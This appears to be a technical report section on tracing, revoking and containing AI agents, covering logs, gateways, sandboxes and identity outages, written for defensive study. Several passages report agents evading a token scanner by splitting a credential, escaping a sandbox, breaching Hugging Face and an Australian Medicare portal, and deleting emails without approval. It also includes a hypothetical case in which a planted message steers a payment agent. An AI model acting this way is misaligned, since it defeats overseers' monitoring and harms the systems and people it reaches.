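Suppose that at 9:35 a false message reached the shared mailbox, stating that Corvey Paper had taken over Harland Print and would now collect its invoices. Both companies are in the supplier register. The agent believed the message, and at 10:07 it paid Corvey €4,300 for an invoice from Harland. The next day, an investigator starts from the bank statement and works backwards:

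| Record | Entry | Identifier to look up next |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | €4,300 to Corvey Paper | payment P-5512 |
| Payments service's access log | P-5512, from request R-881 at 10:07:03, by ap-agent-02 for clerk-0417 | request R-881, token 7f3a91 |
| Gateway's log | R-881 allowed: listed supplier, below €5,000 | request R-881, token 7f3a91 |
| Sign-in log | Token 7f3a91 issued at 10:00 to ap-agent-02 for clerk-0417 | agent ap-agent-02 |
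| Inventory | ap-agent-02 pays supplier invoices; its sponsor is the head of finance | request R-881 |
| Trace | The agent opened the Corvey message at 10:06:40, then sent R-881 | the message's number in the mailbox |

The reconstruction depends on each identifier appearing in two records. If the payments service does not pass P-5512 to the bank, the investigator has to match the payment by amount and date, which is unreliable if the company paid several invoices for the same sum.

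The request number, R-881, links the payment to the agent's steps. The token number cannot do this because the agent used token 7f3a91 for every payment after 10:00. Without R-881 in the trace, the investigator has to search for a payment of €4,300 at about the right time. If the gateway's clock is a minute slow, the payment may appear to come before the message that caused it.

If the token named only the clerk, as in impersonation, the payment would look like the clerk's own, and the clerk might have to explain a payment they had never seen. If it named only the agent, nobody could tell from the log who had started the run. Even with both named, the entry shows only that the agent used the clerk's authority, not that the clerk approved this payment. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorization, and here that would take a separate approval record containing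 R-881.

The conversion sub-agent runs at another provider, so its trace is there too. The main agent also has to send its run number with the conversion job, and the provider has to store it. Otherwise the investigator can see that the sub-agent returned €4,300 but not which exchange rate it used.

### Permission, action and reason

The gateway's entry shows that the company's rules allowed request R-881. The payment could still have failed afterwards, for instance if the account was empty. To confirm that money moved, the investigator needs the payments service's log and the bank statement. An operator also needs the service's own records to prove that a revocation took effect.

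Confusing permission with action can also exaggerate an incident. If the agent could read the whole supplier register, its permissions show which bank details it might have seen. The register's access log, if there is one, shows which ones it opened. A company that has only the list of permissions may have to warn every supplier.

The hardest thing to find out is why the agent did something. The trace shows that it opened the Corvey message 23 seconds before it sent the payment request, which makes the message a likely cause but does not prove it. The model may also have written an explanation, but that explanation may leave out what influenced it. A better test is to run the agent again on the same invoice, with and without the message, in a copy of the system that has no access to money. Each version needs several runs, because a model can act differently on the same input.

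### When each step looks acceptable

Some problems show only in the sequence of log entries. If an agent splits a €49,000 invoice into ten payments of €4,900, the gateway allows each one because it is below the approval limit. A monitor that checks all ten together can detect that they bypass the approval rule.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real incident involving a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, to which some OpenAI staff had limited access. While solving a problem, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had its program rejoin them at runtime, which kept the scanner from detecting the complete token.

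The model wrote openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. This explanation was in the record, but the scanner checked only for tokens. On another occasion, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub.

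OpenAI paused the internal deployment and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. If the model appears to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions better during long runs and gave users a clearer view of its actions. OpenAI then restored limited access.

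OpenAI tested the safeguards by re-creating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. Some operators might consider that more serious. OpenAI was testing its own system and gave no figures. It also acknowledged that the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay.

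The post reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since OpenAI restored access, but it covers only the internal deployment. In the same month, OpenAI agents in a separate security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, well before the breach. Staff traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation could continue.

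### The Medicare portal

A more basic failure is that nobody reads the record. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site refused it some non-public data, so it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. There it opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from government emails and text messages, in Australian time:

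| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
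| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 18 September | The agency is still checking its own logs against OpenAI's account |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but should have given notice sooner with partial information.

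The agent didn't sign in, so an identity provider would have had nothing to record, and better sign-in logs would not have helped. According to OpenAI's email, the model got the server to run its commands through the portal's public reporting page, which required no login. The requests reached the portal, and the agency had logs to check afterwards, but it had not noticed anything on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that an investigation would also look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

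OpenAI was able to find the incident in a later review because it had kept records of the agent's run. The volume of records made searching difficult, since the review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. By October, OpenAI was using AI models and about 7,000 dedicated processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which cost more than US$500,000 a day.

OpenAI also began monitoring models during training. Kwon told the inquiry that an alarm now goes off if a model uses the internet improperly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the evidence is a single case and the company's own account.

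People other than the operator can sometimes reconstruct an agent's actions without the operator's help. OpenAI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a little-used German site for software developers, and OpenAI did not disclose the episode. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had kept every version of its pages, but few services do, and most people who run a service would not know which company to ask about unusual activity.

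In November 2026, Australia said it would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says the announcement did not set deadlines or define when a model counts as out of control. The definition will matter, since OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for a month while it decided what to report.

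### What developers disclose

OpenAI's incidents are unusually well documented because governments and journalists investigated them. For most agents, outsiders have to rely on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It includes 45 details about each, such as how users can monitor it and whether it has an emergency stop.

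The index of 30 agents has no public information for 135 of its 240 entries about safety, and for 227 of its 1,350 entries overall. The gaps were most common in the categories covering safety and the agents' interaction with other systems. Monitoring and emergency stops belong to a separate category, so developers apparently disclose more about these features than about their safety tests. Developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents.

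These figures measure what developers disclose. A developer may have a good monitoring system and publish nothing about it, or describe an emergency stop that works badly. The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but did not test the products. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

Much less is known about the companies that run agents. There seems to be no independent survey of how many keep a complete inventory of their agents, or how often anybody reads the logs. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62 percent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, but the survey measures adoption, and they warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Microsoft writes that administrators have been asking how to see which resources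 their agents are using. This suggests that many could not, though Microsoft wrote it while announcing a product feature for that purpose.

### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A full trace of the accounts-payable agent contains everything it read, including suppliers' bank details and private remarks in emails. The personnel department's expenses agent would record even more sensitive information, such as a receipt from a clinic. The traces also show when each clerk starts work and how long they take to approve a payment, so a manager could use them to monitor staff. Storing all the traces in one place creates a new target for thieves, especially if they include a password that an agent has read.

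A company can record an agent's steps without recording the text. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a trace leaves out the messages sent to a model and its standing instructions unless the developer opts in. The company would still know which tools the agent used and in what order. In the Corvey case, the investigator would see that the agent opened a message and then paid Corvey, but would not see the message's text. If the trace includes the message's number, the investigator can read the original in the mailbox, so the company doesn't need a second copy. This fails if somebody has deleted the message, or if the important text was on a web page that has since changed.

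The company could instead keep the text for only a short time, but choosing how long is difficult. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' transcripts after 30 days, the Medicare transcript would have been gone before the review could find it. A short period suits problems that somebody will notice quickly, such as an unpaid invoice that a supplier complains about, but not an intrusion that neither side has noticed.

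Automated review means fewer people read the transcripts. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar intrusions into Australian government sites, and its head of safeguards told the inquiry that it had found none. No staff could read that many, so software must have read most of them. But a company can search only what it has kept, and the people in the transcripts may object to this storage even if no human reads them.

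The right balance depends on the agent. The company has to keep invoices as business records anyway, and one wrong payment can be expensive, so it has good reason to store the accounts-payable agent's full traces and limit who can open them. The expenses agent handles smaller sums and more personal content, so it would be more reasonable to record just its steps and store the text only when a monitor flags a run.

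## Which agents and actions lie outside the console's reach?

Suppose a developer saved a key for the payments service in the accounts-payable agent's settings file while the gateway was broken. The agent can now pay suppliers through the gateway or directly with the key. When the operator disables the agent, the gateway refuses its requests, but the payments service still accepts any request that carries the key. The gateway cannot log those direct requests because it never receives them.

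The company has lost complete mediation, because payments made with the key do not pass through an enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues apply the condition to each tool call, so a check happens every time the agent uses a tool, not only when it first receives a broad credential. They count both reading and writing as tool calls, so looking up a supplier needs a check, as paying one does. These checks would have to cover many tools, since a study they cite found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

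### What one unchecked path does to a revocation

An agent's exposure window depends on its slowest path:

agent's exposure window = the longest exposure window among all the paths by which it can act

If the operator disables the accounts-payable agent at 10:10, its paths might close at these times:

| Path | What closes it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Payments through the gateway | An event message reaches the gateway | 10:10:30 |
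| Reading and sending email | The agent's mailbox token expires | 11:00 |
| Payments with the saved key | Somebody changes the key | No set time |

The agent's exposure window has no upper limit until somebody finds the key. Faster event messages would not shorten it at all.

Methods for confirming that an agent's work has stopped depend on the same condition, because they check only the gateways and services on the operator's list. Liu, Yu and Zhang's monitoring program could correctly report that every gateway had refused the agent while the agent kept using the key to pay suppliers.

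### Agents that the console cannot stop

An agent can be out of the console's reach for several reasons, and each leaves the operator with a different control:

| Agent | Why the console fails | What still works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never registered | There is no record to disable | Blocking its network access, or withdrawing the credential it uses | Somebody has to find it first |
| Uses a person's password or session | Services see only the person | Disabling the person's account and ending their sessions | The person cannot work either |
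| Uses a long-lived key | The service does not consult the console | Changing the key at the service | Every other program with that key stops |
| Has an old record as an ordinary application | Rules for agent identities do not cover it | Disabling the application's record | An administrator has to recognise it as an agent |
| Runs on a personal machine | The console cannot end the process | Managing the device, or stopping the process by hand | The company may not control the machine |
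| Uses a self-hosted model | No model provider can cut it off | Blocking its network access, or refusal by the services it calls | It can keep working on local files |
| Belongs to another organisation | Its record is in that organisation's directory | Refusal by the service it calls | It can continue elsewhere |

One agent can fit several rows. For example, an employee might install an agent on a laptop, sign it in under their own name and tell nobody. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a paper on legal controls for agents, that most organisations have agents in use without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They present this as their understanding and cite no survey.

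NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about the agency's concept paper, describes a common pattern in which people give agents their personal and work credentials. An agent can also ask for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets it request more input from a person during a task. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but NIST notes that it could still be used to collect credentials. The agent could then impersonate the person at every service that accepts that password.

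Long-lived keys spread even more easily because they work for anyone who has them. NIST points out that they are often left unprotected in settings files, notes and logs, so an agent that reads files may find a key that nobody meant to give it. A credential broker prevents this only for agents that never see the key.

An agent can also use another program's authority without seeing any credential. Suppose a company's scheduling program is allowed to make payments, and the accounts-payable agent can send it jobs. When the agent sends a payment job, the payments service receives a valid request from the scheduler. Security engineers call the scheduler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Preventing this requires the scheduler to pass on the identity of whoever sent the job, and the payments service to check that identity.

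If an administrator blocks all agent identities in Microsoft's directory during an emergency, agents that earlier products registered as ordinary applications can still get tokens. The block can also increase the number of such agents, since Microsoft warns that some of its own products may fall back to ordinary application records when agent identities are unavailable. These records lack the tracking and controls for agents, so the administrator should check application sign-ins after imposing the block.

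An employee can also add an outside vendor's agent to the company's directory by consenting to the agent's blueprint. Microsoft has no setting that blocks consent to agents without also blocking consent to other applications. If blocking both would be too disruptive, Microsoft suggests leaving consent on and refusing tokens to vendors' agents that the company has not approved.

A company has even less control over its customers' agents. If a customer gives an agent their password, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. Until such credentials exist, the company can require fresh confirmation for some actions on any account, whether a person or an agent is using it.

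### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw work on her personal email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and hers ran on a Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without waiting. She wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. She told it to stop several times, then ran to the computer and ended its processes.

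By then, the agent had deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* and The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* give much the same account. All three articles rely on Yue's posts and screenshots rather than separate investigations, so they confirm only what she reported.

Yue explained that the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session, and it lost her instruction to wait. Afterwards, the agent wrote a rule about approval into a memory file that survives compression. The agent is now less likely to lose the instruction, but the model still has to follow it.

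Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" message is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If so, the program had a stop control that she did not know about, and her longer messages went to the model as ordinary text. Ending the processes worked because it did not depend on the model. If OpenClaw was using a token from her email provider, she might also have been able to use her phone to revoke it on the provider's website. This would have protected the mailbox but left the agent running on the computer.

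### How Hugging Face responded to someone else's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested acted outside their intended boundary and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had no console for disabling them. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved when it published its first account on 16 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The connection between several alerts revealed the problem, since none was decisive on its own. Staff then had analysis agents work through a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents produced a timeline and identified the affected credentials, so the company knew which ones to replace first.

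Hugging Face first tried commercial models for that analysis, but their safeguards blocked some requests because the evidence resembled an attack. It switched to GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching an outside company. A model provider can't cut off a self-hosted model, which is a weakness when the agent is unwanted, but here it allowed the investigation to continue.

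According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to change their access tokens. The wider replacement was sensible because a log can show that an intruder used a credential but may not show every credential the intruder copied. Hugging Face also improved its alerting so that serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

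These measures closed Hugging Face's systems to the agents, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring in late August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

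### Finding agents and blocking other routes

A discovery scan looks for agents that nobody registered. It might search the directory for applications with agent tags, network logs for connections to model providers, laptops for known agent programs, and shared files for keys. Each search works only if the agent leaves a recognisable trace. A self-hosted model needs no connection to a model provider, and an agent that uses a clerk's browser session looks like the clerk. A scan also shows only what was there when it ran, and somebody still has to act on the results.

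Device management software lets a company control its computers centrally and act on what a scan finds, for instance by blocking unapproved programs, ending a process or locking a laptop. The company must have enrolled the computer, which must be online to receive a command. An agent running with administrator rights may be able to disable the software. Employees' own computers are often not enrolled, and the company can then only cut off their access to its services.

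An outbound gateway checks connections that leave the company's network and normally allows only listed destinations. It works only if there is no other way out, so a laptop that switches to a phone's mobile connection bypasses it. Unless the gateway can decrypt the traffic, it can identify which service an agent contacts but not what the agent asks that service to do. It could allow or block a mail service, for example, but could not let the agent read mail without also letting it send mail.

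In the invoice example, the company could change the saved key and have the payments service accept connections only from the gateway's address. A copied key would then not work from a laptop or another server. This restriction is stronger than a rule on the agent's side because every payment request has to reach the payments service, whichever route it takes. However, the payments service has to support address restrictions, and an attacker who controlled the gateway could still use the key.

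### Supervisors outside the agent's environment

The remaining approach is to put the agent in a closed environment and have a separate program supervise everything that leaves it. NVIDIA (2026) compares this with web browsers, which became safer when they stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page in a sandbox. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, consists of a program called OpenShell and a hardware design called Sentry.

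NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes how the program works. If the company ran the accounts-payable agent in it, a request would go through these steps:

1. The agent runs in a sandbox. The kernel, the core of the operating system, limits which files and networks it can reach. The limits also apply to any code the agent writes and any program it starts.
2. The agent tries to change a supplier's address. Its only network route leads to a supervisor outside the sandbox.
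3. The supervisor checks the request against the operator's policy. For types of traffic that the operator has configured, it can distinguish operations, so it might let the agent read the supplier register but refuse the change.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor acts as a credential broker, adding the real credential and sending the request on.

In OpenShell, a central gateway manages the policies for many sandboxes. A policy prover uses formal logic to check what a policy would permit. If the policy goes beyond the operator's limits, the prover can identify a specific action that would break them. It can check only the permissions included in its model of the system, so it would not detect a route missing from that model.

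Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports NVIDIA's own test, in which agents tried to gain permission to change a protected code repository during ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about proposed policies and wrongly approved one that would have allowed changes. OpenShell rejected that policy before it took effect, and the repository stayed unchanged. The result supports adding a second check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment. But the sessions total only nine hours and involved one kind of target, so they provide little evidence about rare failures or other systems.

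People can also weaken the boundary by approving too much. OpenShell lets agents request more network access, and Salesforce has connected it to the messaging service Slack so staff can approve these requests there. NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, much as repeated sign-in prompts from attackers wear people down.

Sentry monitors the agent from a data processing unit, which handles a server's network traffic separately from the main processor. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, this unit sits on the path between the agent and its AI model, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains. Even if an agent took over the main processor, it should be unable to turn Sentry off. According to NVIDIA, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service uses a different kind of separation, running the program that directs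 the agent on a different server from the sandboxes where the work happens.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can stop an agent "in milliseconds" if it tries to move outside its software boundary. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that NVIDIA had given few details to support such claims, and that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Blycha and colleagues also say the platform can quarantine an agent, but they cite NVIDIA's press release, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the claim.

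Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* quotes NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano as saying that the platform could have prevented the July incident if early model evaluations had used it. That is plausible for a system designed to confine agents, but nobody outside NVIDIA appears to have tested the claim. Sentry also can't see an agent that runs on a laptop with its own model.

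### Should identity or isolation come first?

Most important services already check a credential before they act, so an operator can disable one identity record and affect an agent on a server, a laptop and a container at once, provided the services accept tokens from the same provider. A sandbox has to be set up in each of those places. NIST argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that runs them, and that existing identity standards are the right foundation. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* similarly states that "you can't secure what you can't identify."

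A service that checks a credential doesn't necessarily check the agent's own identity. The agent may be using a clerk's session or a shared key, and disabling the agent's record revokes neither. NIST acknowledges that an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a weakness or find an orphaned credential, one that still works but that nobody manages. In that case the operator needs isolation, because the agent can't use the credential if its sandbox can't connect to the service.

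The companies on each side have products to sell, but they are combining those products. Okta is developing examples of how agents inside OpenShell can connect to business applications through Cross App Access. IBM's identity software works with OpenShell and can record the person as the subject and the agent as the actor.

Which control should come first depends mainly on what the agent can do. The accounts-payable agent has a few fixed tools and doesn't need to run code of its own. Once the company has replaced the saved key and made the payments service refuse direct connections, identity can reasonably be the main control. A coding agent that can read files and run commands has more ways to find a credential or open a connection than anyone can list in advance. For that agent, isolation should come first, because disabling its identity is reliable only if it has no other way to act.

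Isolating an agent does not establish whose authority it is using. Blycha and colleagues argue that an organisation's own runtime rules may determine which resources an agent can reach, but not the authority it acts under. When the accounts-payable agent sends Harland Print's €4,300 to Corvey Paper, it stays inside its sandbox and uses the approved gateway, so the company needs a check on the payment itself.

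## What happens when the identity system is down?

Suppose the company's identity provider stops responding at 10:20, while the accounts-payable agent is working through the weekly invoices. The gateway in front of the payments service can still validate the agent's token from 10:00, but it can't check whether the operator has disabled the agent since then. It can fail open and let payments through, which risks accepting payments from a revoked agent. Or it can fail closed and refuse payments until the provider returns, which stops every agent behind the gateway, most of which the operator has no reason to stop.

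A better protocol would not remove this choice because, as Liu and colleagues point out, nothing can deliver new information to an unreachable gateway. Such a gateway can only apply limits it already has, mainly the expiry time in each token. Liu and colleagues also penalize refusals of legitimate requests when they compare ways of delivering revocations, since a gateway that refused everything would otherwise look perfect.

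The risk of failing open depends on the kind of token. If the token is self-contained, the gateway still makes its usual checks and skips only the check for revocation. A reference token contains nothing the gateway can check by itself, so a gateway that failed open would accept any string, including one an attacker made up. A gateway that uses reference tokens should fail closed or rely on stored answers from the identity system.

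### Three hours without new tokens

Suppose the outage lasts three hours, the gateway accepts any unexpired self-contained token, and agents renew their tokens at expiry. Each agent works until its token runs out and then waits:

stoppage = outage length − remaining token life (zero if the token outlasts the outage)

longest use of withdrawn authority = token life + clock error

The accounts-payable agent's token has 40 minutes left at 10:20, so the agent stops at 11:00 and resumes at 13:20, after 2 hours and 20 minutes. Other agents' tokens expire at other times:

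| Token life | How long agents stop | Longest use of withdrawn authority, before clock error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes to 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 to 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 28 hours | About 89% don't stop, and the rest stop for up to 3 hours | 28 hours |

Switching from one-hour to five-minute tokens lengthens the average stoppage by about 27 minutes and cuts the longest time an agent can keep using withdrawn authority by 55 minutes. That may be a good trade for an agent that pays people, but it is less favourable in a short outage. A ten-minute provider outage stops every agent with five-minute tokens but only one in six with one-hour tokens.

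Renewing tokens early lets agents keep working through short outages. If agents renew one-hour tokens after 30 minutes, as SPIRE does with its certificates, every token has at least half an hour left when the outage begins. A half-hour outage then stops no agents, and a three-hour outage stops them for at most two and a half hours. Agents make twice as many token requests, but the longest an agent can use withdrawn authority is still one hour.

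Clock error matters most for short-lived tokens. A gateway whose clock is two minutes slow will accept a one-hour token issued at 10:00 until 11:02. If a gateway is configured to tolerate a five-minute clock difference, a five-minute token can work for ten minutes.

These limits also hold only if the identity provider has recorded the revocation before it starts issuing tokens again. If the operator presses "disable" at 10:30 and the console returns an error, the agent's record doesn't change. At 13:20 the agent gets a new token and goes back to paying the wrong supplier. The operator should keep a list of failed revocations and block those agents at the gateway until the console accepts the changes.

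### Leases and silent event channels

The company could put a lease on the gateway's copy of the agents' permissions, so that the copy expires unless the gateway keeps renewing it. Suppose the lease lasts 15 minutes and the gateway renews it every five. In normal operation, a revocation reaches the gateway at the next renewal, within five minutes. If the gateway loses contact with the identity system, the lease has between 10 and 15 minutes left. The gateway can therefore keep working through any outage shorter than ten minutes, and a revoked agent keeps its access for at most 15 minutes. When the lease ends, the gateway refuses requests even if the agents' own tokens are still valid.

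Zhu and Wang describe leases and credentials that depend on a regular heartbeat as ways to limit how long authority lasts after the controller is lost. However, a lease doesn't stop a transfer that the payments service has already accepted.

Leases are particularly useful when tokens are long-lived and revocation relies on event messages, as with Microsoft's 28-hour tokens. These tokens keep agents working through most outages, but the gateway may not detect a failed event channel, because it also receives no events when there is nothing to report. The Shared Signals Framework lets a receiver request a test message to check that the channel works.

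If the test message doesn't arrive, the gateway could refuse any token issued more than an hour ago. Agents with older tokens would then need new ones, which are easy to get if only the event channel has failed. If the identity provider is down too, 27 out of 28 agents stop at once. Microsoft already shortens token lifetimes to one hour in some cases where services can't enforce a customer's network rules immediately, such as when the rules list more than 5,000 address ranges.

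### Browsers, add-ons and Mac applications

Ordinary software has faced the same choice for years. To check whether a website's certificate has been revoked, a browser can ask the organisation that issued it. If no answer came, browsers generally failed open, because the issuers' servers were not reliable enough to make every website depend on them. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer working on Google's Chrome browser, argued that this made the check nearly useless against an attacker on the network, who could also block the query. Chrome stopped making most of these queries and instead used a list of revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers in advance.

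Firefox failed closed in May 2019, when one of the certificates behind its add-on signatures expired. Firefox accepts only add-ons signed by its developer, Mozilla, and it rechecked signatures about once a day, so add-ons stopped working at different times for different people. Mozilla first suspended the recheck, which protected people whose add-ons still worked, and then distributed a new certificate. The expiry did not make the add-ons less safe, but failing closed removed a protection, because one of the disabled add-ons was NoScript, which Tor Browser uses to block potentially dangerous scripts. A company could lose a protection in the same way if an outage cut off its fraud-detection agent's access.

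When a person opens an application, the Mac may check with an Apple server whether the developer's certificate has been revoked. On 12 November 2020, that server was responding very slowly, and connected Macs waited for it, so applications took a long time to open or seemed to freeze. Macs with no internet connection skipped the check and opened applications normally. Some people blocked the server's address on their own machines, which fixed the delay but also turned off the revocation check. A gateway that fails open therefore needs a short timeout, or a slow identity system can do as much damage as one that is down.

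### Google's policy check

On 12 June 2025, a fault in Service Control disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google customer whose checkouts and payments were failing, reproduces Google's full report. Requests to Google Cloud's programming interfaces depend on Service Control, which is part of the system that checks authorization, policy and quotas. In late May, Google had added a quota check that contained a programming error. The error had no effect until about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, when a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted, and crashed again.

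Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) gives Google's preliminary figure of three hours for the whole incident, while ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* gives about seven hours, including the knock-on effects.

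Callers received "service unavailable" errors. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, the fault did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. An agent on a Google virtual machine could therefore have kept running while its calls to Google's services failed. Its operator might have had trouble finding out why, because Google's status page was also down for about an hour and some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud.

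Google said it would make Service Control fail open, so that it could keep serving requests when one of its checks failed. This is sensible for quotas, since usually some customers would exceed their limits for a few hours. It would be much riskier for authorization, because a revoked agent might get access. Google did not list the checks that would fail open, so customers can't be sure that revocation would still work in such an outage.

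Google also promised to spread global changes gradually, leaving time to detect mistakes. That conflicts with revocation, which should reach every gateway in seconds. An operator could introduce new rules one region at a time but send a message that disables a single agent to every region at once. Such a message can normally do no more than stop that agent, but the gateways would still have to reject a malformed one without crashing, which Service Control failed to do.

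### Amazon's sign-in and permissions

Amazon's outage began late on 19 October 2025, when two copies of a program that updates network addresses interfered with each other. This left DynamoDB, a database service, with no address in the Northern Virginia region. Many other Amazon services rely on DynamoDB, including those that check identities. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives times for each effect.

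The service that issues temporary credentials in that region returned errors or responded slowly for 88 minutes overnight and another 88 the next morning. If it had failed completely, agents with one-hour credentials would have stopped for between 28 and 88 minutes each time. For about an hour and a half, many people also could not sign in to the console with ordinary Amazon user accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon outage breaks the internet* reports that the outage affected permission updates that depended on Northern Virginia. An operator trying to remove an agent's permissions might therefore have been unable to sign in, or to make the change after signing in.

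Some of these effects reached customers outside Northern Virginia. Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, looked up user groups through that region, so customers in every region could not run queries with their Amazon identities. Redshift's local accounts kept working. An operator with gateways in three regions should check whether all three depend on an identity service in one of them.

Amazon had designed its support site to fail open, bypassing the system that held account information if that system did not respond successfully. During the outage the system responded, but with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A test that only disconnects the identity system would have missed this fault, so the operator also needs to test slow and wrong answers.

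### Microsoft's identity failures

Virtualization Review (2026) describes how Microsoft has built redundancy into Entra and the services it depends on, for instance by using several providers of network addresses at once. Entra still went down for several hours on 29 October 2025 because of a fault in Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to Microsoft's services.

Other failures affected only part of the control authority. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) includes these:

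| Date | What failed | Cause | Duration | What customers experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | The gateway for managing cloud resources, in Azure's US government regions | An automatic key change cut the gateway off from its access policies | 3 hours 9 minutes | Management requests failed |
| 22 December 2025 | Privileged Identity Management, which gives administrators their roles for a limited time | A configuration change overloaded the service | 10 hours 25 minutes | Some could not switch roles on or off |
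| 3 February 2026 | Managed identities in the East US and West US regions | A surge of requests and retries after an earlier fault | 5 hours 57 minutes | Some software could not get tokens |

In the 8 December failure, as in the one at Mozilla, a routine security measure made a control unusable. The resource gateway couldn't read the policies, so it couldn't determine who was allowed to do what.

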